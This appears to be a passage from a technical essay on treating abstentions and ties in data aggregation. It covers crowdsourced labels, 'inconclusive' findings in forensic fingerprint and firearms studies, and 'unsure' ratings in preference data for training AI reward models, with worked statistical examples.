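A worker could also report how sure they are of each answer. Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, conclude that this doesn't improve the combined answer. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into L equal levels, and each worker reports the level that contains their chance of being right. The best weight under their method is still μ⁻ⁿ for any L.

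The reports' only remaining use is to estimate μ, and they were less accurate for this than the alternatives. With four levels, the organiser reads every top-level report as 0.875, the midpoint of 0.75 to 1, so the estimate stayed at 0.875 once the true average passed about 0.9. Even eight levels, near the limit of what people can distinguish, gave worse estimates than gold questions or treating the majority answer as correct. All three methods produced almost equally accurate final classifications.

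This result applies to one voting rule. Li and Varshney give each worker a single weight for all their answers, so a worker's confident answers count no more than their hesitant ones. Suppose one worker answers "yes" at the top level of four and two others answer "no" at the third level, which runs from 0.5 to 0.75. Taking the middle of each range, the likelihood ratio is 7 × (0.6)² = 2.52, which makes "yes" about 72% likely. But if all three answered the same number of microtasks, the μ⁻ⁿ vote goes to "no". Li and Varshney note that confidence would matter if the organiser knew it exactly, but the example shows that rough levels can matter too, provided they are honest and accurate.

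The study also used only theory and simulation. In Shah and Zhou's work, real workers were more accurate when they reported higher confidence, so confidence reports seem worth collecting. An organiser can use gold questions to measure how often answers at each confidence level are right, then weight answers by those rates.

### When skipping depends on the true answer

The cancellation fails if workers skip more often when the true answer is "no" than when it is "yes". These skips are informative abstentions, meaning that their probability depends on the true answer, so dropping them biases the result. In oversight, this could happen because a flawed proof is harder to follow than a sound one, or because a rater senses that something is wrong but can't find it.

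The general statistical theory of this problem goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *Block-Conditional Missing at Random Models for Missing Data* (2011) gives the three categories now in use. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that Rubin's paper did not mention the first of these.

- **Missing completely at random:** whether a value is missing has nothing to do with the data. A rater's internet connection drops.
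- **Missing at random:** it depends only on data the organiser has. Raters skip long outputs, and the organiser knows the length of every output.
- **Missing not at random:** it depends on the missing values themselves. Raters skip the outputs they would have marked as flawed.

An organiser can ignore the reasons for skipping in the first case. The same is true in the second after accounting for length, as long as the skipping and answering processes don't share parameters. They do share one if skilled workers skip less, and a worker's skips are then evidence of how far to trust their answers. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), "missing at random" is the weakest simple condition under which analysts can leave the skipping process out, and Rubin advised modelling the process explicitly. An organiser who assumes nothing about it can only calculate best-case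 and worst-case bounds on the result.

Suppose 10% of an AI system's outputs are flawed, and each rater skips 40% of the flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones. Three raters look at every output and respond independently. Out of 10,000 outputs, 1,000 are flawed, and all three raters skip 64 of these (0.4³). The other 9,000 are sound, and all three skip 9 of these (0.1³). An output that all three skip is therefore flawed with probability 64/73, or about 88%. If the organiser's records leave out skips, this output looks as if nobody had seen it, and the estimated chance that it is flawed stays at 10%.

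If raters skip 40% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones, each skip multiplies the odds of a flaw by 4. One skip raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 31%, two raise it to 64%, and three to 88%. If those rates were reversed, three skips would lower it from 10% to about 0.2%. The organiser therefore needs to know how often raters skip each kind of output, which can't be worked out from the total skip rate.

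The calculation also depends heavily on the raters being independent. Three raters may all skip an output because it is very long or because the instructions don't cover it. Suppose that on some share of outputs either all three skip or none does, while each rater's own skip rates stay the same.

| Share of outputs on which the raters act as one | Chance of a flaw after three skips |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
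| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 31% |

Even a small correlation between raters' skips removes most of the evidence gained by combining them. Independent raters all skip a sound output only once in a thousand times, so even an occasional shared reason for skipping accounts for most of the sound outputs that every rater skips. If the raters always skip together, three skips provide no more evidence than one.

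AI judges are especially likely to share reasons for abstaining. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes their correlated mistakes to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts, and warns that methods which assume independence overcount their agreement. The warning concerns verdicts, but the same causes could easily make several judges abstain on the same cases.

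### "Can't judge" as an extra response

Organisers can estimate how informative skips are with a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It describes each rater by a table, called a confusion matrix, that gives the probability of each response for each true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the model's two main assumptions, which are that a rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' errors are independent given the true label. To include abstentions, the organiser adds "can't judge" as one more column. A rater from the example might have this table.

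| True state | Responds "flawed" | Responds "sound" | Responds "can't judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Sound | 5% | 85% | 10% |

Each response multiplies the odds of a flaw by the ratio of the two entries in its column. Suppose two such raters respond "can't judge" and a third responds "sound". The odds start at 1/9, and the responses multiply them by 4, 4 and 15/85, which gives a probability of about 24%. An organiser who dropped the skips and used only the third rater's accuracy would put it at 3%.

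The organiser can estimate these tables without knowing the true labels. The usual procedure starts from a rough guess, such as the majority verdict on each output. It estimates each rater's table as if the guess were correct, uses the tables to recalculate the probability that each output is flawed, and repeats the two steps until the figures barely change. If a rater often skips outputs that others call flawed, a "can't judge" from that rater becomes evidence of a flaw. For outputs that everyone skips, the model extrapolates from outputs that at least some raters judged.

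This procedure sorts outputs into the two groups that best explain the pattern of responses. When raters are correlated, those groups may be "hard" and "easy" rather than "flawed" and "sound", for example if raters mostly agree about which outputs are too long to check. A set of gold questions would expose the mistake.

Camilleri and Williams (2019), in *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model*, had to decide what blank responses meant in 27.5 hours of observations of caged mice. Two or three annotators labelled each half-hour segment using one of four lists of behaviours, and were told to leave a moment blank if the behaviour wasn't on the list or if they were unsure. Camilleri and Williams reasoned that trained annotators would almost never all be unsure at once, so they treated a moment that everyone left blank as a behaviour not on the list. They treated the other blanks as missing at random.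 The data gave some support to their interpretation of the moments everyone left blank, because the share of such moments depended on the list and fell to almost zero for two of the four.

They then simulated data with known answers and compared their full method with a standard Dawid-Skene model that pooled all the lists and treated the blanks as missing at random, an assumption they call "clearly incorrect". Their method recovered the true behaviour with an F1 score of 0.864 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.785 for the standard model. Only part of this gain may be due to the blanks, because their method also translated between the four lists. The simulated data also came from their own fitted model, which favours their method.

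An extra column also adds numbers to estimate for each rater, which is a problem when there are few outputs. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined ratings from five AI judges, none of which could abstain. On 1,600 news summaries, Dawid-Skene scores correlated with human ratings at 0.555, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526, so Dawid-Skene lost nearly all of its advantage.

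Ahn's alternative comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score tests. Each output has a single hidden quality θ, and the probability that judge j rates it at level k or higher is σ(αⱼθ − βⱼₖ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. αⱼ measures how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the thresholds βⱼₖ measure how strict the judge is. Describing a judge on a five-point scale then takes 5 numbers instead of the 25 cells of a confusion matrix. This method reached 0.550 on samples of 50 summaries.

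"Can't judge" doesn't fit on such a scale, because placing it between "flawed" and "sound" would treat an output that nobody understood as one of middling quality. An organiser could instead add a second equation, which Ahn's model lacks, that makes the probability of skipping depend on θ. This would keep informative abstentions with only a few extra numbers per judge.

### Labelling rules that abstain

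In *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), the evaluators are short programs, or rules, that users write to label some examples and abstain on the rest. To find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease, one rule might look the pair up in a database and another might search for the word "causes". A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, then combines their votes into labels for training another system.

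In the basic model, rule i gives a label with probability βᵢ and is right with probability αᵢ when it does. It abstains with probability 1 − βᵢ whatever the true label, so abstentions cancel out, as they do for Li and colleagues' workers. Later work kept this assumption, including *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) and *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020), which notes that the estimated label does not directly depend on the parameters for how often a rule abstains.

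Yet many rules abstain for reasons closely tied to the true label. Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, found that users mostly write rules that apply a single label when a pattern is present and otherwise abstain. Suppose 10% of outputs are flawed, and such a rule flags 60% of the flawed outputs and 2% of the sound ones. It abstains on 40% of the flawed outputs and 98% of the sound ones, so an abstention lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 4%, whereas the basic model would leave it at 10%.

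The 2018 version treats abstaining as another output a rule can give, and estimates a separate accuracy for each label instead of one for the whole rule. Across three tasks (classifying names, relations and radiology reports), modelling one-label rules this way raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the abstentions and how much from the separate accuracies.

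Whoever wrote a rule can read its code to see why it abstained. But a human rater's "can't judge" could mean that the output is more likely to be flawed, less likely or just as likely as before, and the organiser has to check some of the skipped outputs to find out which.

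## How "inconclusive" findings by forensic examiners are scored

Forensic scientists have tested examiners on pairs of fingerprints or bullets whose origin the scientists know. The examiner answers that the two match, that they don't, or that the comparison is "inconclusive". The scientists can then count how many of these abstentions were on matching pairs and how many on non-matching ones. They still disagree about whether an inconclusive answer is an error. The dispute matters in court because American judges consider a method's error rate when they decide whether a jury may hear the evidence.

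### How examiners reach a conclusion

A fingerprint examiner first decides whether a latent print, the often smudged mark left at a crime scene, is clear enough to compare. If it is, the examiner compares it with a reference print from a known finger and reports an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive finding.

Firearms examiners compare bullets, or the cartridge cases that hold them before firing. They begin with class characteristics, which all guns of one design share, such as calibre and the number of grooves in the barrel. If these match, the examiner looks through a microscope for individual characteristics, the fine marks left by imperfections in a particular gun. Enough agreement leads to an identification and enough disagreement to an exclusion, which firearms examiners call an elimination. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners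 (AFTE) divides the cases in between into three grades of inconclusive:

- **A:** some agreement, but too little for an identification.
- **B:** neither agreement nor disagreement.
- **C:** disagreement, but too little for an elimination.

No measurement determines how much agreement between marks is enough for an identification. *How to make better forensic decisions* describes each examiner as setting two thresholds on a scale of similarity and answering "inconclusive" for everything between them. Two examiners who see the same marks can give different answers because their thresholds differ. Laboratory policy also affects when examiners abstain. The FBI does not let its examiners exclude a gun on individual characteristics unless they have access to the gun. Without it, an examiner who sees two bullets with the same class characteristics can only identify or abstain, however much the fine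 marks differ. An abstention required by this rule is not evidence of the examiner's skill or lack of it.

### Studies with known answers

Researchers call these tests "black box" studies because they record examiners' decisions but not their reasoning. In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744 pairs. They chose difficult pairs and took the non-matching ones from close results in a search of a national fingerprint database. Luby and Kadane (2025) reanalysed the responses in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*. Examiners made false identifications on 0.1% of different-source pairs and false exclusions on 7.5% of same-source pairs. They answered "inconclusive" on about 47% of same-source pairs and 21% of different-source pairs, not counting prints they had already judged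 unfit for comparison.

In 2014, the Ames Laboratory of the US Department of Energy published a study in which 218 examiners compared cartridge cases. According to Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, 1.0% of different-source comparisons led to false identifications, 65% to exclusions and 34% to inconclusives.

A second study, by the FBI and Ames, covered both bullets and cartridge cases. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers. To make the task hard, the designers used steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and guns that had mostly come off the production line one after another. Each set contained one questioned item and two from a known gun, and about a third of the sets matched. Examiners worked without the second opinion that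 laboratories often require.

In their own study, Guyll and colleagues had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons, using guns that had circulated among the public. The table gives the inconclusive rates from the three studies that allow a comparison, and the factor by which an inconclusive finding multiplies the odds that a pair matches.

| Study | Inconclusive, same source | Inconclusive, different source | Effect on odds of a match |
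|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 47% | 21% | × 2.3 |
| Bullets, FBI and Ames | 20.5% | 65.5% | × 0.31 |
| Cartridge cases, FBI and Ames | 23.9% | 50.6% | × 0.47 |
| Cartridge cases, Guyll and colleagues | 6.5% | 35.9% | × 0.18 |

An inconclusive finding was evidence for a match in the fingerprint study and against one in the firearms studies. Jurors in a firearms case, however, may take "inconclusive" to mean "could well be the same gun". Guyll and colleagues argue that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive firearms results to the defence, because such results tend to favour the accused.

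### Three ways to score the same answers

Suppose examiners judge 1,000 different-source pairs and return 10 false identifications, 650 exclusions and 340 inconclusives, close to the proportions in the 2014 Ames study.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10 / (10 + 650) | 1.5% |
| Counted as acceptable | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Counted as errors | (10 + 340) / 1,000 | 35% |

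The first figure is the selective error rate, which a council of advisers to the US president recommended using in 2016. The 2011 fingerprint study and Monson and colleagues used the second figure.

Whether inconclusives are counted as correct or left out makes little difference when abstentions are fairly rare. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that a handwriting study had in effect counted them as correct. Leaving them out raised the study's false-positive rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) that they had not counted inconclusives as correct, since these lowered the reported rates of correct decisions too. The choice matters more for the FBI's different-source bullets, where abstentions outnumbered verdicts. The error rate there is 0.7% if inconclusives are counted as acceptable,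 2.0% if they are left out and 66% if they are counted as errors.

The scoring method also changes how an examiner can get the best score. If an inconclusive counts as correct, then by Chow's rule the examiner should abstain unless certain, and if it counts as an error, the examiner should always guess. If inconclusives are left out, the examiner gets the lowest error rate by answering only the easiest pairs. None of these scoring methods matches the stakes in a criminal case, where a false identification can convict an innocent person and a needless inconclusive can withhold evidence that would clear one.

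### Can an inconclusive be a mistake?

Itiel Dror and Glenn Langenburg argued in 2019 that examiners should not answer "inconclusive" when the evidence is good enough for a verdict, because this lets them avoid difficult decisions. A year later, Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed scoring such answers as errors. A panel of experts, or the majority of examiners in a study, would decide which pairs of samples contained enough information for a verdict.

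Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, support this view with a 2023 proficiency test from the commercial provider Collaborative Testing Services. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. On the three difficult bullets, 19% of answers were false identifications, 32% were correct exclusions and 48% were inconclusive. The company accepted both exclusions and inconclusives as correct. Leaving out the inconclusives would have raised the false-positive rate from 19% to 37%.

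The fourth bullet came from a different type of gun, with visibly different grooves, and 275 examiners excluded it. A few still answered "inconclusive". Scurich and Albright attribute those answers to a failure of training or perception. Poor evidence can't explain them, since nearly everyone else saw the difference.

Examiners also change their minds about identical evidence. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners on some of the same pairs of prints after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive.

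Monson and colleagues defend inconclusives as an essential safeguard against false identifications. A bullet can deform on impact, corrode or pass through a dirty barrel, and may not carry enough marks for anyone to judge. An examiner who says so has made no claim about which gun fired it that could be wrong. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) uses decision theory to argue that abstaining can be a sound choice, much as Chow's rule implies when errors have serious consequences.

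Defenders also distrust the expert panels. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases. A panel can therefore mark a correct examiner as mistaken, and this is most likely with difficult evidence, where a panel would help most.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024). They judge an inconclusive as appropriate or inappropriate, depending on whether the examiner followed the method. They don't judge it as correct or incorrect, because the examiner hasn't said where the evidence came from. The few inconclusives on the fourth bullet would be inappropriate under any method that requires examiners to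 exclude when class characteristics differ. For the other three bullets, nobody can apply the distinction until firearms examiners have clear criteria for how much disagreement is enough to exclude.

### What the abstaining examiners would have guessed

Participants in this argument have mostly overlooked the evidence from the grades of inconclusive. Grade A leans towards a match and grade C leans away from one, so each can serve as a rough best guess. In the FBI and Ames data, 23% of the 2,172 inconclusives with one of these grades leaned the wrong way, while only 2.4% of the 4,580 definite verdicts were wrong. Examiners therefore abstained mostly on cases where they would have made far more mistakes, which is when abstaining is useful.

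They also had some idea of the answer, since about three quarters of the leanings were right. A court that treated every inconclusive as an absence of evidence would discard that information. Another 1,750 inconclusives were grade B and had no leaning. The comparison is approximate, because some examiners may have used grade C when their laboratory's policy ruled out an elimination. Scurich and Albright also cite an analysis of the first Ames study which found that examiners applied the AFTE grades inconsistently.

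Luby and Kadane instead ask whether inconclusive findings cluster on certain examiners or certain pairs. In their illustration, eight examiners each judge four pairs, and a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. The abstentions reflect the examiners if two of them abstain on every pair and the others never do, but reflect the evidence if all eight abstain on one pair and nobody abstains on the rest.

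Real data fall in between, so Luby and Kadane fit a model in which examiner i gives a verdict on pair j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ + ζⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the examiner's general readiness to decide and ζⱼ is how easily the pair lends itself to a decision. The examiners' share of the inconclusives, r, is the variance of θ divided by the sum of the two variances. A "failure rate" then counts that share as failures:

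(errors + r × inconclusives) / all comparisons.

For different-source fingerprints, r was 20% and the failure rate was 4.2%, compared with a reported error rate of 0.1%. For different-source bullets, examiners who made at least some eliminations on individual characteristics had an r of 87% and a failure rate of 51%.

The failure rate, r, measures disagreement among examiners, not error. If all examiners were equally timid, r would be zero and the model would attribute every needless abstention to the evidence. When examiners disagree, r doesn't show whether the cautious ones abstained too often or the bold ones took too many risks. Biedermann (2026), in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, asks whether the failure rate implicitly treats some inconclusives as errors.

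The model is more useful for finding where examiners can no longer judge. If different examiners abstain on the same pairs, those pairs probably lie near or beyond the boundary of reliable oversight. The fingerprint study had many pairs on which either every examiner abstained or none did, but the bullet study had few, so its abstention rate reflects the examiners' habits more than which bullets are too hard.

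### Reporting more than one error rate

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021) revisited several firearms studies in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* and found that inconclusive rates also differed starkly between regions with different norms for training and reporting. In some regions, examiners abstained notably more often on different-source pairs.

Hofmann and colleagues also consider a fourth way of scoring, which treats an inconclusive as an exclusion because neither links the suspect's gun to the crime. In the example of 1,000 pairs, this leaves the error rate at 1.0%. But it counts every inconclusive on a same-source pair as a false exclusion, which would raise the false exclusion rate for the FBI's bullets from 2.9% to 23%.

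They also distinguish between rates conditioned on the true source and rates conditioned on the examiner's decision. A court needs the second kind because it knows only the decision, but those rates depend on the mix of pairs in the study. Different-source pairs produced 87% of the inconclusives on the FBI's bullets. With equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs, the figure would have been 76%.

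Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of outcomes, with rows for matching and non-matching pairs and columns for identification, inconclusive and exclusion, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. They illustrate what a single error rate hides with two hypothetical methods, each with 1% false identifications and 1% false exclusions. The first gives inconclusives on 10% of matching pairs and 40% of non-matching pairs, and the second reverses those rates. An inconclusive is therefore evidence against a match in the first method and for a match in the second.

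Scurich and Albright would collect a confidence rating with every judgment, so that researchers could draw a risk-coverage curve instead of relying on each examiner's choice of threshold. Biedermann wants to replace the three categories with a statement of how strongly the observed marks support one source over another. Morrison (2025), in a commentary on research by Aggadi, Zeller and Busey, prefers to calculate that strength from measurements and statistical models, which others can check more easily than a person's impression. Either of these last two approaches would remove the scoring problem, but Biedermann acknowledges that data on how distinctive the marks are are still scarce. Publishing the full table requires no new data, so laboratories could do it now.

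### Do examiners abstain more when they know it is a test?

Participants in the FBI and Ames study knew they were taking part in research, partly because the rules required their informed consent. Luby and Kadane give reasons why this might make them more or less cautious. Examiners may be more cautious in a study because a low rate of false identifications would help their profession and they are not penalised for an inconclusive. In casework, their laboratory may answer to the police or prosecutors, which could push them towards identifications. But examiners might take more risks in a study because a mistake there sends nobody to prison. Monson and colleagues expect the lack of real consequences and of the usual second checks to offset any extra care in a study, but they did not test this.

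The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids the problem by mixing mock cases into its ordinary work, much as an organiser hides gold questions among real ones. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 such cases. Examiners made no false identifications or false exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" on 74% of different-source comparisons and 31% of same-source ones.

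Comparing these figures with the FBI and Ames study doesn't give a consistent answer.

| | Houston, blind | FBI and Ames, declared |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different source | 82% | 65.5% |
| Cartridge cases, different source | 66% | 50.6% |
| Bullets, same source | 57% | 20.5% |
| Cartridge cases, same source | 5% | 23.9% |

The Houston examiners abstained more often in three of the four groups, although they thought the cases were real. If knowing about a test made examiners more cautious, we would expect the Houston examiners to have abstained less often. But Houston deliberately included difficult evidence, and two examiners had to agree on each answer, so the table can't isolate the effect of knowing about the test.

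Scurich, Albright and members of the Houston laboratory addressed the question in a 2025 paper, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners*. The Hawthorne effect is people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is observing them. Undark (2026) reports that the forensic scientist Todd Weller, whose testimony the paper quotes, objected to comparing national studies with tests inside one laboratory. The journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. A better-controlled experiment would give the same examiners equally difficult evidence in declared tests and in apparent casework, and would assign each item at random to one or the other.

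Examiners who volunteer for studies may also make fewer errors than the wider profession. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, found evidence of this in one ballistics study. They also concluded, using data from a fingerprint study, that ignoring missing answers probably makes error rates look too low.

Even a modest change in caution could shift the measured point where oversight stops being reliable. In the example of 1,000 different-source pairs, examiners might be less cautious in casework and give verdicts on 160 of the 340 pairs they called inconclusive in the test. If a quarter of those verdicts were wrong, roughly the share of examiners' leanings on different-source pairs that were wrong in the FBI and Ames data, there would be 40 more false identifications.

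| | False identifications | Exclusions | Inconclusives | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 10 | 650 | 340 | 66% | 1.5% |
| Casework | 50 | 770 | 180 | 82% | 6.1% |

With an error limit of 5%, these comparisons would fall inside the boundary in the test, although the same examiners would be outside it in casework. If examiners are instead more willing to reach a conclusion in tests, they will look less reliable than they are in casework. Asking for a best guess after every inconclusive would help in either case, because researchers could then estimate the error rate at the coverage examiners have in casework.

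## "Unsure" and tied comparisons in the data that train language models

Raters who compare two AI answers often can't say they're unsure, because the form asks only which answer is better. Forensic examiners, by contrast, are allowed to say they can't decide whether two bullets match. Developers train language models on the raters' choices, so how developers record a rater's doubt affects what the models learn.

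### How comparisons train a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, gives its current form. Let d be the reward for answer A minus the reward for answer B. The probability that a rater prefers A is

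σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This probability is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1 and 88% when d is 2. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both does not change it.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If d is the reward for A minus the reward for B, the loss for a pair is −log σ(d) when the rater chose A and −log σ(−d) when the rater chose B. At d = 1, these losses are 0.31 and 1.31. If 73% of raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest at d = 1. The reward difference therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, and it depends on how the developer handles answers from raters who had no preference.

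*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. A user wanted help planning an outdoor running routine. One answer asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for. The dataset records the first answer as better. Other researchers trained ten reward models on the same dataset, and the average difference between the models' scores for the two answers was 0.003.

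### Five ways to record "unsure"

A developer whose rater is unsure about a pair has five main options.

| Record | Loss for the pair | Effect on d |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | −log σ(d) or −log σ(−d) | Pushes it towards the chosen answer |
| Drop the pair | None | None |
| Soft label of 0.5 | −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) | Pulls it towards 0 |
| Tie | −log P(tie) | Pulls it towards 0 |
| Separate category | −log P(unsure) | None, if a separate model predicts "unsure" |

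A soft label is a target between 0 and 1 that replaces a definite choice. If raters choose at random when forced to pick a response, each response gets half the choices on average. Forcing a choice then gives the same average loss as a label of 0.5, but adds noise.

Raters who are forced to choose may not choose at random. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists known biases in preference data, including preferring longer answers and giving too much weight to how an answer begins. These biases seem especially likely to influence a rater who has no other basis for choosing. A reluctant choice can also be informative. Firearms examiners who answered "inconclusive" leaned the right way about three quarters of the time, and a label of 0.5 would have discarded those leanings.

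Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers, and 48 prefer A, 11 prefer B and 41 are unsure. Labelling the unsure responses 0.5 gives A the equivalent of 68.5 votes to 31.5, and the best-fitting reward difference is log(68.5/31.5), or 0.78. Dropping the unsure responses leaves 48 votes to 11 and a difference of 1.47, nearly twice as large.

### A model with room for ties

In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow ties. In their model, a rater states a preference only if one answer seems better by more than a threshold, log θ:

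P(A preferred) = σ(d − log θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred).

When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and ties never happen. When θ is 3, raters call two equally good answers a tie half the time, and ties become rarer as the difference in quality grows.

| d | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 11% |
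| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% |

The 100 raters' responses in the example fit this model with θ close to 3 and a reward difference of about 1.0. If the model is right, the 0.5 labels made the estimated difference too small, and dropping the unsure responses made it too large.

Liu and colleagues work out the first error in general. When raters break ties at random, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns the probability that A wins plus half the probability of a tie. The difference it learns is

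d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))].

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the difference. With θ = 3, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.77, and no difference shrinks by more than 0.51. Liu and colleagues propose a correction for existing datasets collected without a tie option. They also trained language models on data that included ties, and the tie model did better than the ordinary one. But human data with ties was scarce, so they had other language models label the ties.

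Whether dropping ties distorts the difference depends on how ties arise. In a rival model that Davidson published in 1970, ties reduce the votes for both answers by the same proportion, so the ratio of A votes to B votes stays the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The true difference in the example would then be 1.47, and dropping the ties would not distort it. Counts from a single pair fit both models equally well, so a developer has to compare the two models on many pairs.

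*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tests both tie models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It calculates an answer's reward from how much more probable training has made that answer. In one experiment on Chinese-to-English translation, the researchers used automatic quality scores to classify pairs of translations as clear preferences or ties.

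A model trained only on the clear preferences recognised 87% of new clear preferences but only 33% of new ties. For most ties, it gave one translation a probability near 1 of being preferred. Training on both kinds of pair with the Rao-Kupper formula raised accuracy on ties to 72% but lowered accuracy on clear preferences to about 75%. Adding the same ties to ordinary DPO training, which has to treat one translation as the winner, made the model's translations worse, but adding them with either tie model did not.

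### Why "equally good" and "can't tell" need different records

Both tie models assume that raters hesitate because the answers are close in quality. But a rater who can't follow either of two proofs may also hesitate, even if the proofs are far apart in quality because one is valid and the other has a subtle gap.

Suppose the reward model has learned from easier proofs to reward sound reasoning, and it scores the valid proof 2 points higher than the other. If the developer labels the pair 0.5, the loss is 1.13, but it would be only 0.69 if the scores were equal. Training therefore pushes the two scores together. Treating the label as a Rao-Kupper tie with θ = 3 makes that push about 1.8 times as strong. After enough of these labels, the reward model may learn to ignore validity in proofs too hard for the raters, although no rater thought validity was irrelevant.

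Dropping the pair leaves the lead of 2 unchanged. It would also leave a lead for the flawed proof unchanged, if the reward model had learned to score neat formatting highly. The reward model has to extrapolate from the pairs that raters could judge, and the translation experiment shows how extreme its extrapolations can be. A recorded tie would have supplied the missing information about two translations of equal quality, but the raters had no such information to give about the two proofs.

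A developer can try to measure how much the reward model is extrapolating. One method in *RewardUQ* trains several versions of the model and uses their disagreement to set lower and upper limits on each reward, which give a range for the probability that raters would prefer A. If the limits for both answers are −0.1 and 0.1, the range is 45% to 55%, which fits two answers known to be equally good. If they are −1.1 and 1.1, the range is 10% to 90%, which fits two answers that nobody has been able to judge. Labelling the second pair 0.5 would train every version to score the answers equally, and the range would narrow even though nobody had learned which proof is valid.

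Some developers use such ranges to choose which pairs to send to raters next. If the developers have deleted the "can't tell" responses, this method may keep selecting pairs like the ones raters have already failed to judge. The ranges also need checking. In *RewardUQ*'s experiments, the reward model's size and the model it started from affected performance more than any other choice.

Dropping pairs also distorts the reward if the abstentions are informative. Suppose one answer in each of 1,000 pairs is more polished, and the polished answer is better in 700 of them. Raters judge 90% of these 700 pairs. In the other 300, the polish conceals a mistake, and raters sense that something is wrong but reach a verdict on only 40%. Even if every verdict is right, the polished answer wins 630 comparisons and loses 120, so it appears to be better 84% of the time instead of 70%. The reward for polish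 rises from 0.85 to 1.66. Labeling the unjudged pairs 0.5 would reduce it to 1.13, which is closer but still too high.

A separate category for "can't tell" lets the developer measure how common such responses are and send a sample of the pairs to someone with more expertise or time, though it doesn't remove this bias. The developer can also train a second model to predict from the prompt and the answers how likely a rater is to respond "can't tell". The predictions would show which kinds of task raters struggle to judge, without training the reward model to treat the answers as equally good.

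### What developers do with doubtful comparisons

Meta's raters for Llama 2, a 2023 language model, had to choose the better of two answers and then grade how strongly they preferred it. The lowest grade was "negligibly better / unsure", which didn't distinguish raters who saw almost no difference from raters who couldn't tell. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), Meta used the grades to change the reward model's loss for a preferred answer A to −log σ(d − m), where d is A's score minus the other answer's score. The margin m runs from 0 to 1 and is larger for stronger preferences, which trains the reward model to score those answers further apart.

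At the bottom of that scale, m is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one for a definite choice. An "unsure" rating therefore still raises the reward of whichever response the rater chose. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Meta discarded pairs of similar responses for Llama 3 in 2024.

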